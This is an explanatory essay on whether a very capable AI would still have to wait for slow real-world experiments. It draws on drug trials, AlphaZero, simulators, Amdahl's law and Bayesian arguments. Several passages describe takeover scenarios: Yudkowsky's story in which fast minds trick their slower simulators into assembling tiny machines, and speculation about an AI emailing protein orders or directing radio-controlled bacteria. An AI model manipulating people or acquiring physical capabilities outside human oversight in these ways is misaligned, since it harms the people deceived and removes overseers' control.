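# Can AI Solve Important Problems Without Real-World Experiments?

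## The question and the kinds of feedback an AI can learn from

Suppose an artificial intelligence could reason far better and faster than any scientist. It is an open question how far it could get by thought alone on problems such as curing a disease or building a new kind of engine. A real-world experiment is a deliberate change made to a physical or social system to see what follows, such as giving a drug to patients or firing a rocket engine on a test stand. Such experiments take time, and a faster computer does not make cells grow faster. Some writers conclude that even a very clever AI would have to wait for the results. Others expect better reasoning, practice in simulation or faster laboratories to remove most of the wait. The dispute in its present form dates from about 2008, when the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *Thinkism* that intelligence alone cannot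 solve such problems. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, published a story about fast thinkers who needed very little data.

The drug rentosertib shows how time is spent in drug development. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, designed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has a median survival of three to four years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work. One program combined molecular measurements of patients' tissue with text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials, and ranked the proteins that a drug might act on. The top-ranked protein was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in that enzyme.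 Getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical work took about 18 months, compared with a usual three to five years according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

Even those 18 months included laboratory work, because chemists had to make the molecules and test them. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK, but liver preparations cleared them too quickly and they dissolved poorly, so the team redesigned them. Tests in mice and rats followed, then a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, then a 12-week trial in 71 patients. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The company expects to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in that time, so no patient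 can supply a full result in less than a year, however quickly a computer designed the drug. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects the process from the start of this trial to approval to take three to four years if things go well, which is at least twice as long as the whole search for the target and the molecule.

### Four sources of feedback

Feedback is any signal a learner can use to check whether its prediction or action was right. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human experts and found that practice without feedback does little to improve skill. Weather forecasters, who repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon learn whether it came true, become good at it, while intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right. An AI also needs feedback, which it can get from four sources: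 existing data, exact simulators, approximate simulators and real-world experiments. These sources differ in speed and reliability.

Existing data are observations and experimental results already on record, which an AI can study without acting in the world. Chess players learn from such records when they guess a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then look it up. Ren and colleagues tested their target-finding software similarly. They trained the models on data published before a certain date, then checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up after that date. This feedback is immediate because the answers are already recorded. However, the test rewards a model for predicting what the industry would find interesting, and a target that interests the industry can still fail in patients. Where nobody has taken the relevant measurement, an AI can try to infer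 the result, but the records cannot directly confirm the inference.

A simulator is a program that computes how a system would respond to an action, using either written rules or a model fitted to data. Exact and approximate simulators count as separate sources of feedback because only an exact one is sure to give the same answer as the real system. A chess simulator is exact because the written rules fully define the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given these rules but no human games. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For each position, a neural network outputs a probability for every move and a number v, its estimate of how the game will end. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win,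 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², the squared gap between result and estimate, and to bring its move probabilities closer to those produced by a look-ahead search.

After four hours of playing itself, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). Millions of practice games fit into a working day because none of them needed an outside opponent or a physical board.

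Street traffic has no complete rulebook, so a driving simulator can only be approximate. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions of miles in simulation. Its newest simulator is a learned world model, meaning that its rules are learned from recordings rather than written by a programmer. It builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The simulator generates the camera images and laser distance readings that a car would receive. Engineers can use it to simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also replay a real drive to see what might have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding.

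Simulating these events is attractive because a fleet would almost never record them in useful numbers. But if real elephants move differently from the simulated ones, the car has practised the wrong response. Engineers call the loss of performance between simulator and world the reality gap. Their main protection is validation, which means checking the simulator's predictions against measurements that they did not use to build it. Few such measurements exist for events as rare as tornadoes on city streets. Sotala raises the same problem for human behaviour. An AI can simulate how people would react, but only from its present understanding of people, and it needs outside data to learn whether that understanding is accurate.

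A real-world experiment gives feedback from the system being studied. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to a laboratory where machines carry out most of the experiments. They wanted to make protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them in 384-well plates, and instruments measured the protein. GPT-5 then received the results and proposed the next set. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, from $698 for the best earlier recipe.

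Each of those six steps was a serial round, meaning one experiment, or one batch run together, whose result the designer needs before planning the next. The first round tested 7,502 mixtures but counts as one because GPT-5 proposed them all before seeing any results. The mixtures were meant to incubate for 20 hours, yet a round took a month on average. Most of that month presumably went on preparing ingredients, moving many plates through the same machines and making staff improvements between rounds.

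### Thinking time and waiting time

A short formula organises much of the dispute:

T = W/s + n × d

T is the total time a project takes. W is the time the thinking would take at human speed, and s is how many times faster the AI thinks. The number of serial rounds is n, and d is the time each round takes. Studying existing data and practising in a simulator count as thinking here, because both happen inside a computer.

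A hypothetical project with four years of thinking and twelve six-month rounds lasts ten years. The table shows what happens when different terms change.

| Change | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half as many rounds | 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, rounds ten times shorter | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
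| Thinking at human speed, rounds ten times shorter | 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

Thinking a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than half. A thousandfold or millionfold gain would save at most about two more weeks. The last row shows the opposite case, where experiments are fast and human thinking is the slow part.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, doubted that running many processors in parallel would speed up computing as much as its supporters hoped. About 40% of executed instructions were for managing data, which he called housekeeping, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose design might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. If housekeeping still takes a fifth of the time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole only five times, and Amdahl put the ceiling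 at five to seven. His paper contains no equations, but later writers stated the law as a formula in which speeding up a fraction f of a job can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − f) times faster. Thinking takes four of the invented project's ten years, so speeding it up can make the project at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times faster, which shortens it to six years.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same limit to scientific progress. Blekhman does too, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, using the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times faster would save less than 5% of the total. The arithmetic is sound, but people dispute whether each task's share of the time will stay the same, and Duraisamy acknowledges that the shares might change once AI passes some threshold of ability.

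The formula also leaves out money, permits and failed attempts. Rounds differ in length, from an enzyme test to a year-long trial, so n × d stands in for a sum of unequal waits. Scientists think while they wait, so adding the two terms can overstate the total. The terms also affect each other. An AI that thinks 100 times faster could do 100 times as much thinking in each round and perhaps need fewer rounds, or it might produce so many ideas worth testing that it needs more.

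Like researchers in laboratories and clinics, AI researchers have to wait for experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. One main conclusion was that limited computing power for experiments would probably still slow progress, because testing a new algorithm often requires a long, expensive run on many chips.

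Each of the four main views is a claim about which term can shrink. Writers who think slow experiments limit progress expect n and d to stay fairly close to their current values, so the total can never fall far below their product. Writers who emphasize reasoning expect n to fall, because a better thinker would learn more from each result and choose more informative experiments. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, presents a moderate version of this view, granting that excellent choices of experiment can make up for some of the slowness in running them.

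Supporters of simulation want to move rounds from the real world to a computer, where a round may take seconds, and keep real ones mainly for validation. Supporters of autonomous laboratories argue that d can shrink even when the experiment is real, and that large batches can also reduce n. OpenAI, describing the protein project, wrote that "in much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration". The invented project would take about two weeks with no real rounds, and six years with all twelve at their present length.

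### What it means to solve a problem

Some of the disagreement arises because solving a problem can mean finding an answer, knowing that the answer is right, or making it work in practice. Insilico Medicine had found its molecule, rentosertib, after about 18 months. The company only partly knows whether it is a good treatment. In the 71-patient trial, the group on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, more than the roughly 80 millilitres that count as a meaningful difference, but the trial was small, and short for a disease that progresses over years. No regulator has approved rentosertib, so it has not yet solved the problem in practice.

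In chess the three meanings coincide, which is one reason games can be a misleading guide to medicine. Someone who says an AI could cure a disease by thinking may mean it could write down the right molecule. Kelly, who wrote in The Technium that an intelligence without experiments "can have thoughts but not results", had living patients in mind. Both claims could be true of the same drug. Even if an AI were sure of its molecule from the first day, the drug would still have to go through the 52-week trial, unless regulators came to accept the AI's prediction instead.

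## The view that slow experiments set the pace

People who hold this view accept that an AI could think very fast. They argue that scientists are held back mostly by missing facts, which can be learned only by acting on the world. Because physical processes take time that faster thinking can't shorten, they conclude that the waiting time, n × d, stays long however fast the AI thinks.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

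Kelly was answering some people who expected that an AI smarter than any human would, within hours of appearing, learn to design artificial proteins and email orders for them to laboratories. Two days later it would have the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine. Kelly wrote in The Technium that what would really happen the next day was "not much". He used the word "thinkism" for the assumption behind the forecast, that intelligence alone can solve problems.

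His main argument is that intelligence can't make up for missing data. He wrote that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, or go from the records of nuclear fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Even physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider.

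Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows when this argument holds. Take two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and let D be all the existing data:

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the data are collected. On the right, the first factor is the odds beforehand, and the second is the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the data were equally probable under both, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how intelligent the person calculating them is. Only a new measurement for which the hypotheses predict different results can then change the odds.

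A better thinker could still make progress by finding good reasons to favour one hypothesis from the start, such as its simplicity, or by noticing a consequence that everyone else overlooked. If there is such a consequence, the second factor was never 1. The argument therefore depends on the claim that existing data fail to separate the remaining hypotheses. Kelly asserts this for ageing and cancer without showing it. The claim is plausible for both, but hard to establish without a better thinker to look for overlooked consequences.

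Kelly also argues that most experiments on living organisms take days, months or years, and he sees no way to speed up a cell's metabolism. Blekhman, a biologist, writes that researchers must spend many months culturing cell lines and breeding mice to the right genotype, and that some mouse models of disease give no meaningful result until the animals are old. Blekhman adds that experiments fail and have to be repeated, and that approvals for work on patients, animals and pathogens can take many more months.

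Kelly discussed simulation as a way around this at more length in an April 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He argued that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. A program that modelled every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does. Someone must also test the model, and the testing can go no faster than the real thing. He granted that simplified models help researchers choose the most promising paths.

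Both points about simulation need qualifying. A simulation can safely leave out details that don't affect the answer. For example, an astronomer can compute where Mars will be in a century without modelling its dust storms. Testing a simulation also doesn't always mean waiting for new data, because researchers can check it against existing measurements. The objection is strongest for things that have never happened before. If a chemist made a drug last week, there are no twenty-year records of people taking it, so a model's twenty-year forecast for that drug would take twenty years to check directly.

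Kelly still expected AI to speed up discovery significantly, partly by generating questions that no human would ask, and he closed the 2017 essay by saying that he could be wrong.

### Hibbard on interaction with the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used a similar premise to argue against secrecy in AI. He had campaigned for openness about how AI works and what companies use it for. Critics feared that publishing the code would help careless or malicious people build dangerous systems. That fear is greatest if AI could go quickly from human level to far beyond it, known as a fast takeoff. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and that "knowledge increase requires interaction with the world", so he concluded that a fast takeoff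 was unlikely. He also thought that early human-level systems would be hard to hide, because their use of resources and their dealings with the world would reveal them.

Hibbard stated the premise in one sentence and gave no measurements to support it. His conclusion also requires interaction with the world to be slow, which the premise does not establish. But an AI can interact with the world by asking a million users of a website a question, and get its answers within an hour.

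Sotala replied to Hibbard that people have left an enormous record of their behavior in online videos, forums and mailing lists, and that an AI could download this record and check its predictions about people against it. He also thought an AI could learn mathematics and software security with little outside contact. He conceded that physics would probably need new experiments, but thought an AI might gain enough capability from the easier subjects alone.

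This is a fair answer to a claim about how suddenly an AI could become powerful, because the AI could take any route to power. It is much weaker for someone with pulmonary fibrosis, who needs progress in one particular field and gains nothing from an AI that avoids fields where experiments are slow.

### Amodei's five limits

The most detailed list of limits comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which is trying to build very capable AI. Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory work through a computer. He then asked what would limit this workforce, an idea he took from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He listed five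 limits and called his answer a guess.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware, materials, conversations with people and much existing software all run at their own fixed speeds. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, because each builds on the last. A large project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can reduce, equal to the number of sequential experiments times the duration of each (n × d).

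Amodei's point about the need for data is close to Kelly's main argument, and both use particle physics as an example. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he thinks the data is lacking in quality more than quantity. He once worked on measuring many proteins at once, and the results didn't show basic facts such as which type of cell a protein came from or what stage of its cycle the cell was in.

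He uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the prediction is useless. The standard example is three bodies moving under each other's gravity. He thinks even a very powerful AI could generally predict such a system only slightly further ahead than people can now. This is because the error grows exponentially. If it doubles every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. More experiments do not remove this limit.

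It is less clear how much of human affairs is like this. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are already close to them. He cites a tournament in forecasting world events in which the best amateurs were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

Constraints from humans include the laws on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei notes that nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but regulation or misplaced fear has held them back. An AI with good values would not break laws or hurt people to get around these constraints. The last constraint, physical law, is absolute. For example, nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

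Only two of the five, the speed of the world and the need for data, are directly about experiments. Someone could think experiments are easy to speed up and still expect regulators to slow progress, or the reverse.

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, which he thinks ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments. The other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He finds that equally implausible, especially if the AI can act in the world as well as analyse.

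He expects instead that the other factors severely limit intelligence at first, but that over time it "routes around" them. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. It might also help build the instrument that collects the missing data, or help reform the clinical trial system. The limits never disappear entirely, so he forecasts a large but limited speed-up in biology.

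Some readers thought Amodei had put the ceiling too low. One person replying to him on the forum LessWrong asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it, when AIs would put more intellectual labour into finding one than civilisation has put into any topic so far. This is a reasonable doubt about any particular bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that a way around exists, much less that it could be found and built quickly, since a new instrument or a new kind of cell test needs experiments of its own.

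### Learning from deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, consider what happens outside the laboratory, when people start using a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. One reason for the comparison is that much of the knowledge an AI needs to be useful appears only once people use it. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing.

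Part of the reason is that nobody has written the knowledge down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, highlights its point that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, held in the heads and habits of its staff. Companies keep other knowledge as trade secrets, and privacy rules put still more out of reach. The other part is that a system can do a task impressively in a demonstration and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it, and its developers find many of the failures only when real users run into them.

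Gathering those failures takes time for two reasons, which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her piece with Narayanan. Developers have to wait for the data to come in, and people may not want to be test subjects while the developers fix the faults. That reluctance also slows data collection. A company can't put a thousand times as many unproven cars on the road to collect driving data a thousand times faster. It has to start with a few, fix what goes wrong and then expand. Narayanan notes that self-driving took decades.

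A smarter system still needs many trials to show that it rarely fails. Suppose a developer wants to show that a product fails less than once in N uses. If the true rate were exactly 1/N, the chance of seeing no failure in 3N uses would be about e⁻³, or 5%. So the developer needs around 3N uses without a failure to be 95% confident. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 clean uses, and to show a rate below one in 100 million miles of driving takes about 300 million clean miles. The number of trials depends on how rare failures have to be, not on how intelligent the product is. A developer can need fewer trials only by having other grounds for confidence, such as a simulator that has already been validated.

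Real-world testing therefore slows progress more when mistakes do more harm. A faulty suggestion from a coding assistant usually wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time, so a company can release the assistant to millions of people and learn from all of them at once. A company has to release self-driving cars more gradually because a faulty driving decision can kill someone.

In September 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI itself, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In May 2026 they repeated in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that many speed limits, including the work of building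 products, reorganising workplaces and satisfying regulators, delay the economic effects of a new capability. But they made an exception for misuse, because attackers don't have to answer for their mistakes and can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption.

This argument is mostly about making something work in practice. It is a good reason to expect AI doctors or driverless lorries to spread slowly, but a much weaker reason to think that an AI could not find the right molecule or engine design, because those answers do not usually come from watching customers.

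### Three claims that people run together

"AI has to wait for experiments" can mean that experiments are necessary, that they are slow, or that they are the main limit on progress today. Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Experiments are necessary only if the existing data leave open at least two answers that call for different actions, and no available simulator is good enough to choose between them. Particle physics seems to meet this condition now. Sotala's counterargument is that existing records could be used to answer more questions than anyone has yet asked, so people may overestimate how many experiments a problem needs. Even when a problem does need experiments, that implies very little about how quickly it can be solved, since it may need only one experiment that lasts an afternoon.

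The claim that experiments are slow is about d, the length of a round. It holds for a very capable AI only if the wait comes from the thing under study and no quicker measurement can replace the slow one. The 52-week rentosertib trial comes close to meeting both conditions. The GPT-5 protein project does not, because incubation took only about five days of its six months. Blekhman's list includes some waits set by the thing under study, such as a mouse growing old, and others set by how fast people work, such as lawyers handling a contract between two universities.

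The usual reply is that much of the delay comes from how the work is organised, and that better organisation or more machines could remove it. Amodei adds that clinical trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit requires a large study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and were approved in nine months. Even if both replies are right, experiments would still take time. Even David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want AI to learn mainly from its own experience, accept that physical trials may slow progress.

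The claim that experiments are the main limit today is the hardest to support, because it is a comparison. For it to be true, waiting for results must take up more of a project than thinking, funding, permissions and everything else, or at least shortening the wait must help more than improving any of those. Whether this is true varies by field. Duraisamy estimates that in pure mathematics, perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is deep thinking and routine mathematical labour, and that AI could plausibly make the work ten times faster. Ten times is also the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law when only 90% of a job can be made faster.

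Amodei disputes the claim even for biology, where it should be strongest. He argues that a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or altering living things, drive much of the progress, and that a shortage of talented people holds them back more than a shortage of experiments does. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. By his account, biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way.

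The example is less clear-cut than he suggests. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. For some of the 25 years, scientists lacked facts as well as insight. A cleverer scientist might have thought of that experiment much sooner, but someone would still have had to run it.

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor question the common expectation that AI will speed up science as it spreads to every part of the work. One reason, given in their September guide, is that competition among researchers can turn productivity gains into an arms race that produces little of value to society. If they are right, the main limit in some fields is neither thinking nor experiments.

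Whatever the main limit is now, experiments will become a bigger one as thinking gets faster. In the hypothetical ten-year project, making the thinking 100 times faster raises the share of time spent waiting from 60% to 99%, even though the experiments are no slower.

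## The view that better reasoning makes most experiments unnecessary

People who hold this view accept that experiments are slow. They argue that scientists need so many because people learn so little from each one, and that a better thinker could manage with far fewer. In the formula T = W/s + n × d, they expect n, the number of serial rounds, to fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this view in a short story. He and Nate Soares, another writer on the risks of AI, later listed practical ways to avoid or shorten tests.

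### Yudkowsky's story about wasted evidence

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One night the stars begin to flicker. Each second, one star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the pattern as a string of bits, which stops after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits.

The bits form a grid. After years of work, physicists have narrowed the explanations to two theories, that the grid is a flattened picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by simple rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the picture theory. By the fifth grid, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

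In Yudkowsky's story, the senders are slow, rather dim beings who run our universe as a simulation. Humanity has half a billion years to think while three days pass for them. People work out the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and trick someone into mixing vials whose contents grow into tiny machines. Yudkowsky means the humans to represent a fast AI and the senders to represent us.

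He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He goes as far as claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He agrees that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer, but he objects that people assume this limit is close to human performance. As an analogy, he points out that a supernova's power is also limited, yet a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

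Sotala reaches a similar conclusion from biology. The birth canal limits the size of human brains, which also use a lot of energy and send signals slowly. These constraints are unrelated to how much a mind can learn from evidence, so it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped helping at exactly the human level. Extra intelligence also seems to keep helping within the human range. In a study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, 32% of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter, though a doctorate is only an indirect sign of how well someone learns from evidence.

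### How much one bit can tell

The limit that Yudkowsky has in mind is easy to derive. Suppose an investigator is choosing among many hypotheses, and each predicts whether the next bit will be 1 or 0. Let p be the total probability of the hypotheses that predict 1. With probability p the bit is 1, which rules out the other hypotheses and removes 1 − p of the probability. With probability 1 − p the bit is 0, which removes p. On average the investigator can expect to remove

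p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A lucky bit can remove more, but not on average. Identifying one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses therefore takes about 40 fully informative bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The first message from the stars has 100,000 times as many bits, but it is repetitive, and repetition adds no information.

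The same formula shows how choosing better experiments could reduce n. If researchers are already 99% sure how a test will turn out, they can expect it to remove only about 2% of the probability and provide about 0.08 bits of information. They would need about 500 such tests to single out one hypothesis in a trillion. If they could always find a test with two equally likely outcomes, they would need only about 40, with no change to the laboratory. Both numbers would be lower in practice because most instruments return much more than a yes or no.

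### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In simplified form, it considers every possible computer program and discards those whose output contradicts the data so far. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that output 1 next with the total for those that output 0.

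The method needs little data if the world follows a short rule. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if a program of L bits generates the data, the method makes at most about 1.4 × L wrong predictions in total. For a 1,000-bit program, that means at most about 1,400 errors, however long the data continue. But changing the programming language can add a large constant to L. The theory therefore gives no guarantee that holds in every language for a fixed amount of data.

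Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable method can learn every pattern a computer can generate. For any prediction program, a second program can run it at each step and output whichever bit it rated less likely, or either bit if it rated them equal. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though a computer generated it.

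Approximating the method does not preserve the guarantee. A real machine must eventually stop refining its estimate and answer, and Sterkenburg notes that any computable rule for when to stop makes the method less than universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge. Yudkowsky uses the method only as a limit. He doubts that even a superintelligence would come close to it, though he would not bet on this at extreme odds.

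The limit applies to a thinker with infinite computing power, so it cannot show how far a real AI would get. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies what a thinker with limited computing power can learn, and its findings partly support Yudkowsky's view and partly weaken it. The paper argues that computation creates structure a limited thinker can use, so thinking longer about old data can yield new knowledge, even though classical information theory holds that processing data cannot add information to it. For example, AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player from only the rules, and mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms.

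However, data can contain an answer that no real AI could extract. For example, cryptographers design programs that turn a short secret key into a long string of bits. The string follows a simple rule, but without the key, no practical computer should be able to tell it from random noise.

### Six ways to replace or shorten a test

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by conceding that a civilisation that thought 1,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology 1,000 times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries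 still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

This is Amdahl's law again, but they think the comparison overstates the problem. Driving faster doesn't shorten the time in the shop, but more thinking can reduce the need for experiments, and they list six ways this could happen.

One way to avoid an experiment is to realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. They compare this to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. The comparison is a little loose, since someone had to learn how robots and objects move before writing the simulator.

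Another option is to find a test that is just as reliable but faster. A country with satellites could test general relativity in less than a day by checking clocks in orbit, instead of waiting for a solar eclipse.

An AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly's essay on thinkism, describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once. If each test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time, but only if the tests fail independently. Tests on 25 dishes of skin cells would all miss a side effect that occurs only in the liver.

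Experimenters can also combine several rounds of tests into one, though the results are harder to interpret. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. A technician could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each digit of the contaminated sample's number is 1 if the corresponding mixture tests positive and 0 if it tests negative. The technician can test all ten mixtures in one round, whereas repeatedly halving the group would take about ten, because each test depends on the previous result. If two samples are contaminated, the results become ambiguous, and the technician needs more mixtures and harder reasoning. For a very fast thinker, that extra reasoning would take less time than extra rounds.

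The fifth way is to build equipment that does the experiments faster. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that the AI would not have to wait for people to carry them out. Both ideas are speculative, and getting either bacterium to work could itself take many rounds of experiments.

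The last way is to skip the test and build something that works whichever of the best guesses is true. By their account, engineers did this with GPS satellites, which had one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. This makes sense when covering every guess has few drawbacks. A satellite can carry a spare clock, but giving a patient ten drugs in the hope that one is right may do serious harm.

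These methods could save a lot of time. The hypothetical project involves four years of thinking and twelve six-month rounds. Suppose an AI thinks 100 times faster and does ten times as much thinking, so it needs only three rounds. The thinking takes 0.4 years and the waiting 1.5, so the project lasts 1.9 years. If the same AI did only the original amount of thinking and needed all twelve rounds, the project would last just over six years.

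The argument is weakest where it assumes that ten times as much thinking would remove nine of the twelve rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much thought it takes to save one experiment. They argue that a civilisation of geniuses running 10,000 times faster than us would notice that it spent most of its time waiting, and would look for ways to wait less. A one-year trial would feel to them like 10,000 years, which would give them plenty of time to find a shortcut. They also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished early, and space probes, which engineers plan with great care because each launch is expensive. These are good reasons to expect some saving, but they don't show how large it would be.

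### Learning without interaction

Sotala replies to Hibbard that an AI can learn from records instead of interaction, drawing on research into how people become experts. Sotala notes that chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents, and that they go back over each grandmaster move they failed to guess. People can do this only for limited periods because it is tiring. An AI with enough computing power could do it with all the data it receives, and could study a vast number of games at once.

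An AI can also learn a lot from records of human behaviour. Sotala cites research in which fairly simple software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. A more capable AI could probably learn more from the same data. But personality is fairly stable and shows up in thousands of small choices. It is harder to predict how someone will react to a situation that is new to everyone, because the records may contain nothing like it.

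Sotala expects physics to need new experiments, but an AI could begin with fields that do not, such as mathematics and programming. It could then use what it learned there to improve its own algorithms.

Some fields might be impossible to learn, however much someone practices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein say that a field has high "validity" if there are stable links between the signs people can observe and what happens next. Medicine has fairly high validity, while long-term political forecasting has almost none. Sotala adds that validity depends partly on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory, so a better thinker might find order in other fields that now look hopeless. That is possible, but the example also supports the need for real-world data, because forecasters needed new measurements from weather balloons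 and satellites as well as theory.

### Whether the evidence contains the answer

Yudkowsky argues that people fail to extract much of the information in their data. Even if he is right, they can do without experiments on a particular question only if the data contain enough information to settle it.

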